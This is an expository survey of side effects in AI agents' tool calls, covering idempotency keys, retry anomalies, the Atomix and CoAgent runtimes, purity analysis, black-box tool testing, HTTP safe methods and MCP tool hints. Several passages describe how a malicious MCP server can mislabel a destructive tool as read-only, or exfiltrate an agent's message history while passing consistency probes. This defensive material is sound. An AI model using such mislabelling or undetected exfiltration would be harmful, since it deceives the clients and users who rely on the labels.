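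The invented `get_message` tool behaves similarly if two agents share its quota. Two calls can run in either order while at least two requests remain, but if only one remains, the order determines which agent gets its message. No label on a single tool can express this. Trofimov and Novikov argue that the declaration belongs with the shared resource, because rules given to one agent can't make its operations commute with another agent's.

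### When the answer to a call gets lost

Suppose an agent calls a tool to pay an invoice, and the connection breaks before a response arrives. The request may never have reached the tool, or the payment may have gone through and only the acknowledgment got lost. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice.

An idempotency key can prevent this. The caller chooses an identifier for the payment and sends it with every attempt. The tool remembers which identifiers it has already handled:

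```
pay(key, amount):
  if done contains key:
    return done[key]
  result = transfer(amount)
  done[key] = result
  return result
```

`transfer` is like an increment, so running it twice moves the money twice. But two calls to `pay` with the same key move the money only once and return the same result.

This protection depends on both the caller and the tool. The caller must reuse the key, because an agent that creates a new one for each attempt can still pay twice. The tool must save the transfer and the key together, because otherwise a crash after `transfer` leaves a payment with no record of its key. It must also handle simultaneous attempts one at a time and keep each key for as long as a retry might arrive.

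Without a key, even an idempotent operation can be unsafe to retry if something else happens in between. Suppose an agent moves a meeting to 5 o'clock and the acknowledgment gets lost. A colleague then moves the meeting to 6. When the agent retries, it moves the meeting back to 5. Idempotence promises only that *f*; *f* ≈ *f*, but here the agent needs

*f*; *g*; *f* ≈ *f*; *g*.

Führmann calls an expression distributive if it satisfies a version of this law, with results included, for every *g*. He proved that expressions that are both central and copyable are distributive. The idea is to move the second *f* next to the first and merge them: *f*; *g*; *f* ≈ *f*; *f*; *g* ≈ *f*; *g*. Moving a meeting to 5 doesn't commute with moving it to 6, so the argument doesn't apply. A key would help, because the calendar would match the second request to the first and ignore it.

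The agent also can't infer from idempotence whether its first attempt succeeded. If a second delete returns "not found", the first may have worked, someone else may have deleted the file, or it may never have existed. This often doesn't matter, because the agent only wants the file gone. But if the user cancels the order while the payment is still uncertain, the agent should request a refund only if the payment went through. Sending the payment again would remove the uncertainty, but it might make a payment that nobody wants any more. The agent needs a way to look up the outcome, or a refund tool that checks whether the payment went through.

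### What happened and what the runtime knows

Trofimov and Novikov built a formal model around this kind of uncertainty. Their histories record events in the world separately from what the runtime, the program that executes an agent's tool calls, has found out about them. For the invoice, the history might be

```
attempt(a1, pay_invoice)
externalize(a1, e1)
observe(a1, unknown)
```

The second line means that attempt `a1` produced the external effect `e1`, here the payment. The third means that the runtime has no reliable information about the outcome. If the request never arrived, the second line is missing and the other two are unchanged. The runtime sees only those two lines, so the payment passes the deletion test for the runtime, at least until it looks up the outcome, but fails the test for the recipient of the money.

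Whatever the runtime does next, it can go wrong:

| The runtime's next step | If the payment went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay again without a key | the invoice is paid twice (A1, duplicated effect) | one payment |
| Treat the invoice as paid and finish | one payment | no payment (A2, missing effect) |
| Issue a refund | the refund cancels the payment | a refund for nothing (A3, orphaned compensation) |
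| Give up without a refund | the payment remains (A4, residue) | no payment |

The codes come from Trofimov and Novikov's catalog of eight anomalies. Trofimov and Novikov classify the blind refund as an anomaly even if it turns out to be correct, because the runtime had no evidence for it. A refund tool that first checks whether the payment happened avoids the problem. The runtime could also wait, but then the task never finishes. They conclude that no procedure can always finish the task safely unless the tool offers a reliable way to establish the outcome. They relate this to classical results about distributed systems but leave a formal proof for later work.

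A language model inside a tool can make retries worse. If the model writes a different email on the second attempt, the recipient gets two conflicting messages instead of two copies of the same message.

Residue can also occur when every answer arrives. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. What the agent needed was an undo operation that satisfies

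*f*; undo ≈ `skip`,

and here the observer is the customer, who has lost 900 euros.

Two more anomalies arise when effects become visible before a task is settled. An agent might send a job offer before the company approves the hire, and the company might then refuse (A5, premature effect). Or one branch of a plan might reserve a room, and another might send invitations that name it. If the runtime keeps the second branch and cancels the first, the invitations name a room that is no longer reserved (A6, contaminated effect). This would be a problem even if the agent could withdraw the invitations.

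The seventh anomaly (A7, conflicting effects) is a failure of commutativity. Two coding agents start from the same version of a file and publish incompatible changes without seeing each other's work, so the result depends on who publishes last. If the changes commute, there is no conflict. If they don't commute but are reversible, the runtime can undo one and apply it again in the right order. If they can't be reversed either, something has to control the order before the agents act. The eighth anomaly concerns outside parties who react to an effect before the agent withdraws it.

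The catalog is useful for finding missing guarantees, but nobody has proved it complete. By design, it also excludes some failures, such as booking the wrong city or labelling an irreversible tool as reversible.

### What Atomix requires from tools

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built *Atomix*, a runtime that delays some effects until it can settle a whole group of calls. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter that declares the resources the tool uses, an idempotency key, and the kind of effect the tool has. Reversible calls, such as refundable bookings, run immediately, and Atomix runs an undo operation if the group fails. Atomix stages calls whose effects it can defer, such as local file writes, and holds back irreversible ones, such as emails, until the group is ready to settle. Meanwhile, the agent receives a message that the call is waiting, so delaying a call works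 only if the agent can continue without the result.

One experiment tested lost acknowledgments on 30 retail tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Each call had a 10% chance of a fault in which the harness let the call take effect and then reported an error. Atomix completed 63% of the tasks cleanly, compared with 30% for a system without transactions. When the harness instead delivered some calls twice, Atomix completed 67% cleanly and the system without transactions 73%. Lost acknowledgments therefore seem to have been the greater problem on these tasks. But the samples are small, and a simpler method that restores a saved state and replays the work reached 57% in both tests, so the experiment doesn't show that Atomix is better than that method.

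Saving and replaying did much worse with irreversible emails. Mohammadi and colleagues made 500 attempts in which a failure or cancellation should have stopped the email. Replay still sent it in 200 of them. Atomix never did, and neither did two other methods when fully configured for email. When the researchers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong effect class, Atomix sent 300 emails. In another test, adapters that declared too few resources led to 66 violations in 200 runs. Atomix relies on these declarations and can't correct a wrong one.

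Atomix's protection against duplicates is also limited to retries within one process. The researchers don't claim that every effect happens exactly once across crashes in a distributed system. If a group contains two irreversible calls, Atomix releases them one after the other, so the second can fail after the first has taken effect. To prevent this, the tools themselves would have to support committing both calls together.

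### What CoAgent requires from tools

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that work on the same data at the same time. Its runtime ranks the agents at the start and aims for the result they would have produced by running one after another in that order. In one measured example, agent A repairs services that run a faulty software version while agent B creates a test copy of one of them. B reads the faulty version before A repairs it, and A lists the services before the copy exists, so the copy ends up with the faulty version. This could not have happened if either agent had finished before the other started.

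The two agents never write to the same object, which meets only one of the three conditions in Benton and colleagues' swap rule. Each agent reads something that the other changes, so giving agents separate objects to write to isn't enough to make their work commute.

CoAgent requires every tool to declare what it reads and writes, and whether a write is "blind". A blind write sets a value regardless of the old one, like "set to 5", so repeating it is harmless. Other writes, such as an increment or the creation of a new entry, depend on the previous state. Tools with reversible writes must also supply an undo operation and, before they run, save the information it needs.

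These declarations let CoAgent repair writes that arrive in the wrong order. Suppose agent A ranks before agent B and a counter holds 3. B increments it to 4, and then A's "set to 5" arrives. CoAgent undoes the increment, sets the counter to 5 and applies the increment again, which gives 6, as if A had gone first. If B had set the counter to 6, CoAgent would leave it at 6 and record A's write without applying it, because B's write would have replaced A's anyway. This shortcut is correct for someone who sees only the counter, but not for someone who expects both calls in the tool's access log. CoAgent holds back an irreversible call, such as a payment, until all agents with an earlier rank have finished.

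CoAgent also relies on the agents' judgment. When a value that an agent has read changes, CoAgent notifies the agent, which uses its language model to choose which of its actions to correct. Lyu and colleagues prove that the result matches the chosen order if the agents judge correctly and use only the declared tools. In 100 trials on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, agents misjudged a notification five times. Uncoordinated agents passed 13% of the trials. CoAgent was about 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another.

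An agent can write the declarations instead of a human developer. In CoAgent, a second agent called the ToolSmith can explore a system and write the tools, including the lists of what each tool reads and writes. Trofimov and Novikov, who also surveyed the labels on 98,291 public tools, note that runtimes like these must supply this information themselves because the standard labels can't fully express it.

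The ToolSmith may read the target system freely, on the grounds that an agent that never writes can't cause a conflict. But exploring a mailbox with `get_message` would use up quota, which might make another agent's next call fail.

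## How can the absence of visible effects be proved or tested?

Runtimes such as Atomix rely on what a developer declares about each tool, and they can't correct a wrong declaration. Someone therefore has to check the claim that a call has no visible effect, by analysing the tool's code or running it.

A log of one run isn't enough to show whether a call had a visible effect. Suppose it shows that an agent called `get_message(17)` and that the sender's server received an image request a second later. The call may have caused the request, or the mail program may have loaded the image in the background anyway. To tell which, we need to know what would have happened in a run without the call.

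*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) made this distinction precise. It describes a run as a sequence of states, called a trace, and a system as the set of traces it can produce. A trace property is a condition on a single trace, such as never writing to the network after reading a file. We can check each trace separately, and one bad trace violates the property. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of traces. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because we have to judge a trace against another one, the trace that results from deleting the secret user's commands. A limit on the average response time across all runs is also a hyperproperty, since a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

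For a deterministic system, two runs can refute the claim that a call has no visible effect. If the observer's view differs between a run with the call and the same run without it, the claim is false, whatever happens later or in other runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a property 2-safety if every violation can be shown in this way with at most two finite traces. But no finite number of tests can prove the claim unless we know something that limits how the tool can behave, because the claim covers every history and the tool could still fail on an untested one.

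If a system makes random choices, it may be impossible even to refute the claim that it has no visible effects. Generalized noninterference requires only that each run have a suitable match among the possible runs. Observing two runs that differ doesn't prove a violation, because an unobserved run may be the match. Clarkson and Schneider proved that, for any finite set of observations, some system could produce them and still satisfy a policy of this kind, so testing can neither prove nor refute such a policy.

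### Searching the code for writes

A proof has to cover every run, so it starts from the code. The simplest approach is to look for writes. An early checker for JML, the specification language for Java, accepted a method only if it performed no input or output, wrote to no object field, and called only methods that passed the same check.

This excludes many harmless methods. Sălcianu and Rinard, in *Purity and Side Effect Analysis for Java Programs*, give the example of `sumX`, which adds up the x-coordinates of a list of points. It goes through the list with an iterator, an object that stores the current position, and every step writes a new position into the iterator. But the iterator didn't exist before the call, so `sumX` is weakly pure.

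Their analysis recognizes such cases by building a graph of the objects each method may use. The graph separates objects the method creates from those it receives or reads from outside. When the method writes to a field, the analysis records the write only if the object may have existed before the call. It also carries these records from each method to its callers. A method counts as pure if no write to an older object remains and no older object it reads is exposed to unknown code.

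The result can be useful even for an impure method. `flipAll` swaps the coordinates of every point in a list, and the analysis describes its writes with the expression

`list.head.next*.data.(x|y)`.

This means the method may start at the list, follow any number of links, and change the x or y of a point it reaches. The links stay the same, so a list that was not empty before the call is not empty afterwards.

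Sălcianu and Rinard ran the analysis on ten benchmark programs. It classified 53% to 63% of the methods in each program, including library methods, as pure, and took less than eight seconds per program. These figures don't show how many pure methods it missed. Saarland University's *What is side-effect analysis?* explains that static analyses, which examine code without running it, are usually conservative. If they can't establish that a method is pure, they treat it as impure.

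The analysis can wrongly reject methods that use caches. It would flag `memoProd`, the multiplication method that stores its latest product, because it writes to an existing object. Sălcianu and Rinard had the same problem with Java's own library, where several classes store their hash codes after computing them. To check methods that used these classes, they set the tool to assume that four common library methods, including `equals` and `hashCode`, were pure. The tool then listed the versions of these methods that did write to existing objects, and they confirmed by hand that every affected field belonged to a cache. They acknowledged that this made the analysis unsound, since they had to trust that the caches affected only performance.

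### Labelling the cache secret

Barnett and colleagues adapted information-flow analysis, a technique from security, to check whether a cache affects anything else. The programmer labels the cache's fields secret and leaves everything else open. The analysis then applies two main rules. Code may not copy a secret value into an open variable, and a branch that depends on a secret value may not write to an open variable. A public method's return value counts as open.

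In `memoProd`, the fields `arg` and `farg` are secret. The branch `if (arg != n)` depends on a secret, but the standard rules allow it because it writes only to secret fields. They reject the line `x.val = farg`, which copies a secret into the object that the caller receives. A fresh multiplication would give the same number, but the rules track where a value came from, and this one came from the cache. Barnett and colleagues found that the standard rules rejected all their examples for this kind of reason.

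They therefore added another rule. Code may copy a secret expression into an open variable if an assertion directly before it states that the secret expression equals an open one:

```
assert farg == f * n;
x.val = farg;
```

The expression `f * n` contains no secrets, so if the assertion holds, the caller gets the same number whatever the cache contained before the call. A theorem prover has to show that the assertion always holds. It does because `arg` equals `n` at this point and, under the cache invariant, `farg` equals `f` times `arg` whenever the cache is full.

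The method `leak()` still fails the check, since no open expression equals `arg`. A method that throws an exception if the cache already holds the answer also fails, because a branch on secret data determines whether the caller sees the exception.

But the analysis also rejects a harmless method if nobody can supply a suitable open expression. Recursive methods, which call themselves, are particularly difficult because the obvious expression may contain a call to the method being checked. Barnett and colleagues noticed this circularity but did not resolve it. They expected simple caches to require little extra work from programmers, though their 2006 paper includes no measurements on a large body of code.

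### Groups of secret fields

Labels help only if it's clear which code may use the secret fields. The earlier work mostly drew this boundary around a whole class. Cok and Leavens considered that too coarse, because often only one or two methods in a class use the cache. Their design for JML puts secret fields into named groups and distinguishes methods by how they may use a group:

- An open method, which is the default, may not read or write the group's fields directly.
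- A query method may read and write them, but it may change no other existing state, and its result must not depend on the group's contents.
- A secret method is a helper that may reveal the contents. Open methods may not call it.

The observer of a group is the code that may call the group's query methods but not its secret ones. A group can belong to a single object instead of a whole class. A list's `equals` method can then call `equals` on the list's elements, even if both methods have caches, as long as the list doesn't contain itself.

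Some reasonable code needs rewriting to fit these rules. In class D, which contains `memoProd`, the method `set` changes the open field `f` and empties the cache by writing to the secret field `arg`. The write to `arg` means `set` can't be an open method, and the change to `f` means it can't be a query method. If it were a secret method, open code couldn't call it. A programmer could move the line that empties the cache into a separate query method and have `set` call that method before changing `f`.

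Inheritance adds another restriction, because a subclass can't override a weakly pure method with a query method that keeps a cache. Cok and Leavens concluded that if a specification might call a method, library authors would nearly always have to declare it a query method from the start.

Cok and Leavens also left a problem with JML's lists of permitted changes unsolved. A collection's `contains` method probably calls `equals`, which may write to a cache. Strictly, `contains` and every method that calls it must then list that cache among the things they may change. One alternative is to assume that any method may change any secret field as long as the invariants still hold. This would spare most programmers from writing the lists, but it would make methods that use a cache harder to verify. Cok and Leavens implemented the design in OpenJML, at the time an experimental version of JML, and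 left its formal proof for later.

### Running two copies in one program

Noninterference is defined by comparing two executions of a program. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) combines the two into a single program that runs the original and then a copy with every variable renamed. If the public variables of the two copies are equal at the start, they must be equal at the end. Tools that check single runs can then verify this property.

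The 2019 reading notes *Secure information flow by self composition* illustrate the advantage with a program that copies a secret to its output and then overwrites the output with 0. Typical flow rules reject the first assignment. The combined program is

```
output  := secret;   output  := 0;
output' := secret';  output' := 0;
assert output = output'
```

Both outputs end as 0 whatever the secrets are, so the assertion holds and the program passes. Clarkson and Schneider generalized the technique to any property whose violations each show up in at most *k* finite traces. We can check such a property as an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the program running side by side.

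For the deletion test, only one copy makes the call. Let `d` and `d'` be two objects of class D with the same `f` and empty caches:

```
d.memoProd(4);
y  = d.memoProd(n);
y' = d'.memoProd(n);
assert y.val == y'.val
```

Both results are `f * n`, so the assertion holds. If we replace the last two calls to `memoProd` with calls to `leak()` and compare their results, the assertion fails because the first copy returns 4 and the second returns 0.

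This program checks only one later call. To cover every sequence of later calls, we still need a relation between the two copies that every method preserves, as in Naumann's proof. Self-composition expresses the problem in a form that a verification tool can work on, but a person or a tool still has to find that relation.

The order in which the copies run also affects what the verifier has to prove. Suppose a program adds up a public list in a loop. If one copy finishes before the other starts, the verifier needs an exact description of what the first loop computed, but if the two loops advance together, it only has to show that their running totals agree after every step.

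In principle, self-composition accepts every program that satisfies the definition. But according to the reading notes, the resulting question is often undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer it for all programs, and it isn't obvious how to combine proofs about parts of a program into a proof about the whole.

### A recursive procedure with a cache

Arora and colleagues found a way to handle the circularity that Barnett and colleagues had noticed. Their check establishes that a procedure always gives the same answer for the same argument, not that it has no visible effect. In slightly shortened form, their factorial example `factCache` is

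```
int g = -1;
int lastN = 0;

int factCache(int n) {
  if (n <= 1) return 1;
  if (g != -1 && n == lastN) return g;
  g = n * factCache(n - 1);
  lastN = n;
  return g;
}
```

The value −1 in `g` marks an empty cache.

| Call | Returned number | `g` afterwards | `lastN` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | −1 | 0 |
| `factCache(3)` | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| `factCache(3)` again | 6, from the cache | 6 | 3 |
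| `factCache(4)` | 24, using the cached 6 | 24 | 4 |

An obvious invariant is that `g` is either −1 or the factorial of `lastN`. To find it, someone has to recognize that the procedure computes factorials. The theorem prover also has to reason about factorials, and many provers are poor at such arithmetic. Arora and colleagues instead let a symbol F stand for whatever function the procedure computes. Their invariant is

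`g` = −1 or `g` = `lastN` × F(`lastN` − 1).

A programmer can read this off the line that assigns to `g` without knowing what a factorial is.

F exists only if `factCache` always gives the same answer for the same argument, which is what we are trying to prove. The invariant mentions F, and the proof that F exists uses the invariant. Arora and colleagues proved the invariant and the existence of F together, by induction on the length of an execution. A recursive call takes fewer steps than the call that contains it, so when we examine a call, we can assume that any recursive call inside it returned F of its argument and left the invariant true.

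The invariant holds at the start because `g` is −1. If it holds before a call to `factCache(n)`, there are three possibilities:

- If `n` ≤ 1, the procedure returns 1 and changes nothing.
- If the answer is in the cache, `lastN` equals `n` and `g` isn't −1. By the invariant, the procedure returns `n` × F(`n` − 1).
- Otherwise, the recursive call returns F(`n` − 1), so the procedure stores and returns `n` × F(`n` − 1). It also sets `lastN` to `n`, which makes the invariant true again.

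The answer depends only on `n`, whether or not the cache was full. The last two cases give the same expression, so the prover needs no facts about multiplication or factorials. With the more obvious invariant, one case would give `n`! and the other `n` × F(`n` − 1), and the prover might be unable to show that they are equal. A correct procedure can therefore fail the check even if its invariant is true.

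Arora and colleagues tried two ways of checking a procedure with a theorem prover. Using the prover to determine directly whether a suitable F exists failed to scale even to simple examples. Using it to search for a counterexample worked better. A counterexample is either two executions that satisfy the invariant at the start and have the same argument but return different results, or one execution that breaks the invariant. If there is none, the procedure passes. If the prover finds one, the procedure may still be correct, because the counterexample may start from a state that can never occur.

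Arora and colleagues tested this on five correct procedures. Three computed factorials with different kinds of cache, one computed Fibonacci numbers, and one found the order for multiplying a series of matrices that takes the least computation. The prover accepted each in less than a second, and the tool rejected several simple procedures whose answers could vary. They describe the evaluation as primarily a sanity check. They wrote the invariants by hand, although they also give a method that finds the one for `factCache` automatically. The matrix example consists of two procedures that call each other, and they ran the tool on only one. Their theory excludes pointers and overlapping calls, so it doesn't yet cover most code behind a real tool.

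### Testing a tool without its source code

An agent's developer often can't inspect a tool's code because the tool runs on someone else's server. What remains is to carry out the deletion test:

1. Choose an observer and record everything that observer can see.
2. Put the system in a known state and run the history with the call.
3. Restore the same state and run the history without the call.
4. Leave out the value that the call returned and compare the two records.

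A script should issue the commands, because a language model might react to the message and change the rest of the history. The tester should also run the history without the call twice. If those two records differ, for example because they contain the current time, a difference between the runs with and without the call may not be caused by the call.

A tester of the invented `get_message` tool who records requests at the sender's server finds a difference at once, but one who records only returned values finds none unless the history is long enough to use up the quota.

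Kovalenko and Redchych's optimizer, which replayed shortened plans in a simulated office, ran a limited version of this test. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests real MCP tools, but its purpose is to detect when someone has replaced a tool with another that has the same description. It records a trusted tool's responses to a set of inputs, later sends some of the same inputs again, and compares the responses. The comparison therefore includes no run without the call. The paper also mentions related 2026 work that generates test inputs for MCP servers to judge whether running them is risky.

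They repeated their probes of 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Of 59 tools, 7 gave responses that differed from the recorded ones, although the specified version had not changed. A tool that passes a paired test today may therefore need retesting later, even if its version number is the same.

Rare triggers are the most obvious thing that such tests miss. Suppose a tool has a visible effect in one of every 1,000 histories that the tester might draw at random. The chance that 1,000 tests all miss it is

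0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

and it takes about 3,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5%. More tests don't help if the trigger lies outside the histories the tester draws from. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, an exact comparison of responses caught eight altered tools once it used 64 inputs. Two others passed however many inputs the researchers drew, because none of the recorded inputs revealed the change, even though it corrupted calls that agents actually made.

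Tests can also miss delayed effects. For example, a mail service might tell senders every Sunday who has opened their messages. A test that ends on Friday would miss this effect. The tester can wait longer or move the system's clock forward, but can't rule out an effect that comes after the last observation.

An incomplete reset can also hide an effect. Suppose the tested call reads message 17, the rest of the history reads it again, and the observer can time the reads. The tested call puts the message in the cache, so the later read is fast. Without that call, the later read should be slow. If the tester runs the history with the call, then runs it without the call but forgets to empty the cache in between, the later read is fast both times and the tool passes. Clarkson and Schneider's theory assumes an observer who can restart the system at will, but a tester with no control over the server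 can't do that. Two fresh accounts can replace a reset only if the service treats them alike.

A tester can miss an effect by removing fields from responses before comparing them. Chen and colleagues remove fields such as timestamps because these change even when the tool behaves normally. In the deletion test, however, a changed timestamp may be the effect being tested for. If a mailbox shows when someone last opened a message, removing that timestamp also removes the evidence that `get_message` changed it.

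Finally, a test can't detect an effect on an observer unless someone records what that observer can see. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a tool could send an agent's message history to an attacker and still pass their test, as long as its responses stayed the same. A tester who runs the tool on their own machine can record all its outgoing network traffic, which covers every outsider who could learn of the call only through that traffic. For `get_message`, the tester could also send a message containing an image hosted on their own server and check whether the server receives a request for it. But if the tool runs on its supplier's server, the supplier can pass information to anyone from there, and the tester has no record of it.

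## What do HTTP and agent tool protocols promise when they call an operation read-only?

A developer who cannot read a tool's code or record everything its server sends has to rely on the supplier's promises. The web has long had such promises. Browsers and other clients send requests to web servers using the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), and each request includes a method, such as GET to fetch a page, POST to submit a form or DELETE to remove something. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), classifies some methods as safe and some as idempotent.

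An HTTP method is safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only. Under the previous version of the standard, quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, "the client does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. The server may still change its own state, for example by updating logs and statistics (MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*) or counters (http.dev's *HTTP Methods*). The standard allows even harmful side effects, because the client didn't request them and isn't accountable for them. For example, if a user clicks on an advertisement and the server charges the advertiser, the request is still safe because the user requested only a page.

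Unlike the deletion test, which depends on what an observer sees, HTTP safety depends on what the client meant by the request. In a message to the HTTP working group, Rose (2017) read the standard as leaving that judgment to the client alone.

If the invented `get_message` were a GET request, all five of its side effects would fit the definition, because the agent asks only for the text of a message. It doesn't ask to fill a cache, change a flag, add a log line, use up quota or contact the sender's server. But the sender can tell whether the call took place, so the call still fails the deletion test for the sender.

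The "read" flag is a harder case because a programmer who knows that fetching a message marks it as read does "expect" a state change. If the documentation makes setting the flag part of the method's meaning, the method is no longer read-only by definition, even though the server behaves as it did before.

The definition is useful because it makes the website responsible for keeping safe requests harmless. Browsers can send these requests without the user asking, for example to load a page before the user clicks its link. If a website deletes a photo whenever it receives a GET request for `photo?do=delete`, a browser that loads links in advance may delete the photo before anyone clicks. The website is at fault because it attached a deletion to a method that clients may use freely, but the definition doesn't prevent the deletion. A guide to HTTP published by O'Reilly warns that a safe method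 isn't guaranteed to perform no action, because that depends on the web developers.

HTTP also defines idempotence by intention. A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list of methods, marks GET as both safe and idempotent, and DELETE as idempotent but not safe. An error message or extra log line from a second deletion doesn't stop DELETE from being idempotent, because the client intended neither. Every safe method is also idempotent, because a client that intends no change still intends none when it repeats the request. As a GET request, `get_message` would therefore count as idempotent even though each call uses up quota.

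The newer QUERY method, which lets a client send a long query and get the results back, makes a more specific promise. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft specification, calls these requests safe "with regard to the resource identified by the request URI", which means the item at the address in the request. The server must not alter that item, but it may use memory or create other items while it works. Weak purity similarly allows new objects, but it protects every existing object, while QUERY protects only the one the client addressed. If `get_message` used QUERY with the message as its target, setting the "read" flag would break the promise, provided the flag belongs to the message, but writing the log line and requesting the image would not.

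QUERY has the same practical benefit as GET. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) explain in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, a later draft, that software can automatically repeat or restart a QUERY without concern for partial state changes.

### Four hints for agents' tools

These labels don't help an agent that calls MCP tools over HTTP, because every call is a POST request, whether the tool reads a calendar or deletes everything in it. MCP has its own labels, which are four hints that the server (the supplier's program) can attach to each tool. The client (the program that calls the tools for the agent) can read them.

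| Hint | If true | If false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not modify its environment | the tool may modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool may make destructive updates to its environment | the tool only adds things | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect on the environment | repeating a call may have an additional effect | false |
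| `openWorldHint` | the tool may interact with an open world of external entities | the tool works in a closed domain | true |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only for tools that aren't read-only. By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints may destroy data, have further effects when called again and interact with external entities.

The Model Context Protocol introduced the hints in March 2025. The changelog for its revision of 28 July 2026 lists no change to them, but it does list two changes that affect what clients can do with them. Under one of these, if the connection breaks while a server is sending its response, the client has to issue the request again with a new identifier. The server then can't recognize the repeat by its request identifier, so a payment tool needs a key among its own arguments to avoid paying twice. `idempotentHint` can indicate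 that repetition is harmless, but, as Trofimov and Novikov point out, it doesn't supply such a key.

The other change requires servers to state how long a client may treat certain responses as fresh and whether shared caches may store them. The requirement covers lists of tools and the contents of resources, which are data that a server offers for reading. The changelog doesn't list tool call results among these responses, so `readOnlyHint` still gives a client no reason to assume that a tool will return the same result when called again.

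Developers can easily confuse these properties. In January 2026, olaservo (2026) proposed adding hints to all 18 tools of an official example server to make it a complete reference. A comment in the proposed code explains `idempotentHint: true` as "Same input always produces same output", but the protocol defines it to mean that repeating the call has no additional effect. A clock tool can satisfy the protocol's definition even though it returns a different time on each call.

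### Whose environment?

A tool is read-only in MCP if it doesn't modify "its environment", but the definition doesn't specify what the environment includes. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for the official C# library, uses the same word when it describes a tool's destructive updates "to its environment". *Struct ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for a Rust library, uses "state" instead, which is no more precise.

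For `get_message`, the right value of the hint depends on the interpretation:

| What "its environment" includes | Effects that count | `readOnlyHint` |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the stored messages | none | true |
| The whole mailbox | the "read" flag | false |
| Everything the supplier's servers store | the flag, the cache, the log and the quota | false |
| Outside parties as well | all of these and the image request | false |

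If the supplier stopped setting the flag, the hint would also be true under the second interpretation, but still false under the last two. Two honest suppliers could therefore give the same tool different labels. A tester who finds a new log line can't tell whether the label is wrong, because the supplier can say the log isn't part of the environment.

Under the broadest interpretations, the hint would be of little use, because almost any tool on a remote server leaves a trace somewhere. HTTP avoids this problem by not counting effects that the client didn't request. MCP's definition concerns what the tool does and makes no such exception, so each supplier has to decide which traces to ignore. In doing so, the supplier chooses an observer, but the client can't see which one.

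The choice matters when a client acts on the hint. PAIML's *Type-Safe Tool Annotations*, a course for users of another Rust library, describes a read-only tool as "safe to call speculatively". If the supplier of `get_message` considered only the text of the messages, an agent that loaded ten messages in advance could alert ten senders and then use only one message.

`openWorldHint` only partly fills this gap. A supplier could label `get_message` as both read-only and open-world, which would warn the client that the tool may contact someone outside. But the client wouldn't know that this contact lets the sender see when the agent opened the message. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the meaning of "outside" also depends on where the server runs, and might be anything beyond a company's network or anything beyond the local machine.

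### Hints from a supplier the client doesn't trust

The supplier writes the labels, and nothing in the protocol stops a server from labelling a tool read-only when it deletes the user's files, however precisely the term is defined. According to the March 2026 post, the people who designed the hints disagreed over this. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including a tool's display title.

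As a compromise, the Model Context Protocol's designers called every property a hint and required clients to distrust hints by default, but a client that knows something about a server may rely on its hints more. The Java library's documentation, *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and says that clients should never base decisions about using tools on annotations from untrusted servers.

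The defaults strengthen Hosmer's argument. A client that applies them strictly already treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous in all four respects, so a hint can change its behavior only by making it less careful, which can do harm if the hint is false. But clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. A client that would otherwise run unlabelled tools without asking can benefit from `destructiveHint: true` even if it doesn't know the supplier, because suppliers have little reason to make their tools look more dangerous than they are.

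If the client does trust the supplier, the hints are more useful. A company that runs its own servers can use them to decide which calls need approval, or combine them with other evidence in a program that enforces its rules. But the post describes this more as an opportunity than a common practice. Most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust and make no further distinction. When the post appeared, no MCP client let users filter tools by their hints or showed the hints when asking for approval. The closest equivalent in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had switched on.

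The post also distinguishes hints from contracts. A hint can help a client make a decision even if some servers get it wrong. But if a client's safety depends on a label being true, something other than the label has to enforce it. For example, a client that must prevent a tool from sending data out needs to restrict the tool's network access or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited permissions.

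Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open at the time, including one for secrets and one for unsafe output. A working group with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies was forming to review them. It also planned to discuss whether servers should attach annotations to responses and whether some annotations should depend on what happens at runtime. Such annotations could help with tools whose effects vary from call to call. A mail tool that requests images only for some messages could report after each call whether it had requested any, but if it had, the sender would already know the message had been opened.

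### What suppliers declare

Trofimov and Novikov measured how often suppliers use the hints. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, and found 18,688 distinct servers. About half had no internet address, so examining them would have meant installing and running their software. They asked the other 9,234 for their lists of tools without logging in. At least one tool came back from 4,838 servers, for a total of 98,291 tools and a median of 11 per server. Most of the rest could not be reached.

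One publisher supplied 44,227 of the tools, or 45.0%, and set all four hints on every one. Removing that publisher changes most of the results:

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| `destructiveHint` set where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
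| Labelled as destructive where this applies | 3.1% | 3.2% |

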